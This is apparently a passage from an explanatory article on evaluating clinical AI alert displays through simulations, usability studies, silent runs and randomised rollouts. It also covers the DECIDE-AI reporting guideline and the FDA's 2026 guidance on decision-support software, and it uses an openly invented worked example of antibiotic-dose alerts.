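This result follows from a rule in the program. With the extra step switched on, the program turned any override with a probability below a set threshold into an acceptance. Suppose a simulated psychologist has a 60% chance of accepting an estimate, a 25% chance of lowering it and a 15% chance of raising it. If the threshold is 20%, every decision to raise the estimate becomes an acceptance, and the acceptance rate goes from 60% to 75%. The result therefore depends on the threshold chosen, and it doesn't show how an extra click would affect a real psychologist. The acceptance rate also includes acceptances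 of wrong estimates.

The paper also reports that the software took less than about 139 milliseconds for 95% of decisions, and concludes that the extra step adds little time. That figure leaves out the time a person needs to read the screen, which would be far longer.

The platform is more useful for finding software faults. An automated browser clicks the dashboard's real buttons, so it can reveal a broken button or a decision missing from the log. The researchers recommend labelling such results as simulated, then running a small pilot with clinicians and adjusting the program to match what the clinicians do.

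### A study with real clinicians

A small study with people can measure how an interface affects mental workload and speed. Zhu and colleagues tested risk curves for dialysis and pregnancy with 16 participants, who each assessed five cases with the AI display and five with a plain summary. Participants reported significantly lower mental workload with the AI. In the 12 sessions with usable recordings, they took about the same time per case, averaging 118 seconds with the AI and 113 without it.

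Participants gave the display 63.9 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, a score the researchers call marginally acceptable. The average was 72 at a regional hospital, but only 56 and 55 in two departments of a leading national hospital. A developer who tested only at the regional hospital would have overestimated the display's usability.

The recordings also showed that senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for junior ones. The five senior clinicians in the accuracy comparison improved from 56% right without the AI to 80% with it, while the three junior ones dropped from 73% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern is worrying enough to test again with more junior staff.

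The researchers deliberately included cases the AI got wrong. In the kidney cases used to compare accuracy, the AI was right 80% of the time, so those eight participants made only about eight decisions with a wrong prediction on the screen. Eight decisions are far too few to show whether the display helped anyone notice a mistake.

### A test plan for one alert

Suppose a hospital wants to test two alert designs for an AI that checks new antibiotic orders and recommends a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function. The one-click display shows the recommended dose and a large "accept" button. The evidence display also shows the latest kidney results with their dates, and its "accept" and "keep my dose" buttons are the same size.

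The hospital recruits 24 doctors, and each works through 24 cases in two sessions. They have eight cases with each display and eight with no AI. The researchers rotate the cases so that each one appears equally often in all three conditions. Every set of eight contains:

| Type of case | Number | Example | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 4 | The patient's kidney function has fallen | Lower the dose |
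| False alarm | 2 | The AI used an old result, and a newer one is normal | Keep the dose |
| Missed problem | 1 | The dose is too high, but no alert appears | Lower the dose |
| Dangerous exception | 1 | The infection is life-threatening, and a lower dose could undertreat it | Keep the dose for now |

(In the cases without AI, the patient is the same but no advice appears.) Independent specialists agree on the right decisions beforehand.

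The doctors write all of a patient's orders for the day, so the alert comes up as part of a larger task. In a third of the cases, the phone rings or a nurse asks about another patient while they are deciding on the dose. The interruptions follow the same script in every condition, so that a display doesn't look worse only because its users had more phone calls.

The software records each decision, how long it took and whether the doctor opened the laboratory results first. After each set, the doctors rate their workload. They also explain their refusals, because a doctor who refuses every alert would get all the false alarms right without detecting a single error. Invented results might look like this:

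| | No AI | One-click display | Evidence display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice: correct decisions | 70% | 94% | 90% |
| False alarm: correct decisions | 85% | 52% | 73% |
| Missed problem: correct decisions | 67% | 46% | 54% |
| Dangerous exception: correct decisions | 83% | 54% | 75% |
| Average time per case | 150 seconds | 95 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 55 | 41 | 45 |

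In cases with an alert, doctors are right 83% of the time with the evidence display and 76% with the one-click display. But nearly half of those alerts are wrong, because the researchers planted errors. Suppose a silent run shows that 90% of the AI's alerts are right and nearly all the others are ordinary false alarms. The one-click display would then do better, with about 898 correct decisions per 1,000 alerts, compared with 883 for the evidence display.

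The one-click display would lead to 36 more correct dose reductions than the evidence display, but also to 21 more unnecessary ones. The evidence display is the better choice if an unnecessary reduction does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a missed one. The dangerous exceptions are another reason to prefer the evidence display.

The test is also too small to prove that either display is safe. Each doctor sees one dangerous exception per display. Even if all 24 doctors handled that exception correctly, up to about 12% of similar doctors might still get it wrong.

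### Why simulations mislead

Reweighting the results corrects for how often errors were planted, but not for how those errors change doctors' behaviour. A doctor who has just caught two mistakes will probably check the next alert more carefully. After 50 correct alerts on a ward, the same doctor may not check at all. Researchers can imitate this by starting the test with a long run of correct advice, but that requires many cases. If one case in 20 contains an error, 24 doctors have to complete 480 cases in total to produce 24 responses to wrong advice.

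Participants also know they are being watched, which tends to make people more careful, but the lack of a real patient may make them less careful. It is hard to know which effect is larger. In the NYU test, researchers directed clinicians to the passive link if they hadn't noticed it, which nobody would do on a ward.

Simulations also reproduce fatigue poorly. The sessions in Zhu's study lasted 60 to 75 minutes, too short for alert fatigue to build up. Simulated phone calls can reproduce interruptions, but not a doctor's tiredness at the end of a night shift. For these reasons, a simulation is better at showing that a display is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If rested doctors who know they are being watched often accept a harmful dose, the hospital should fix the display before going further.

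### From a silent run to real decisions

A silent run measures the AI's accuracy locally, so staff don't have to guess. They compare the AI's hidden alerts with what happened to patients, as the Boston-area researchers did with Epic's second sepsis model. They can also check whether each alert would have come before or after the doctor acted.

Hiding the AI's output during a silent run also prevents it from changing the outcome. Once doctors can see a warning, they may prevent the event it predicts, and a correct warning then looks like a false alarm. However, staff need a plan for hidden warnings that reveal an immediate danger, since leaving a patient untreated for the sake of the test would be hard to defend.

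The test has to continue until it includes enough cases. If the AI catches about 80% of dangerous doses, the hospital needs roughly 62 such doses to estimate that figure to within 10 percentage points. If 20 occur each month, that takes about three months.

In the randomised rollout, the hospital could assign each doctor to one display, so that nobody switches between the two. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between the invented rates of correct decisions on false alarms (52% and 73%), it would need about 83 false alarms per group. If one alert in 10 is false, that means about 830 alerts per group. In practice it would need more, because each doctor tends to respond in the same way each time. Reviewers should judge a sample of the decisions without knowing which display the doctor saw.

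The hospital also needs a rule for stopping the test early. Staff should look separately for patients who went without a drug they needed, to catch delays like those in the Philadelphia trial.

DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the reporting of these first small studies in live care. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe who used the system, what training they had, how it fitted into their work, and how often they followed its advice. They should also report errors, usability, and any changes to the software during the study, because if the display changes partway through, the results cover two different versions. DECIDE-AI doesn't set a threshold for acceptable performance, so a study can follow it fully and still find that the display is unsafe.

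### What the FDA requires in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets the law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
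3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

A drug-allergy warning can meet all four criteria. Software that marks a nodule on a scan fails the first, and a sepsis alarm fails the third or fourth.

The most important change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that the 2022 guidance required a list of options, which critics said forced developers to add artificial choices. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This seems sensible, since the radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists showed that a list doesn't guarantee independent thought.

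The revision also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. The false alarms in the antibiotic plan would be a good test. The evidence display shows the date of each kidney result, so a doctor can see that the AI used an old one. If most doctors accept the lower dose anyway, they aren't reviewing the basis for the advice, even though it is available. The guidance doesn't set a minimum share of clinicians who must notice such an error.

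The rules for generative AI, which includes language models, are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for public comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, and how to evaluate them before and after they reach the market. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). One idea is to assess the AI's competence in a way loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Testing the AI alone wouldn't show whether clinicians can catch its mistakes, so the assessment would also need to include people using the display.

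*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also aims to finish its guidance on what developers must submit before marketing AI-enabled devices and how they should manage the devices afterwards.
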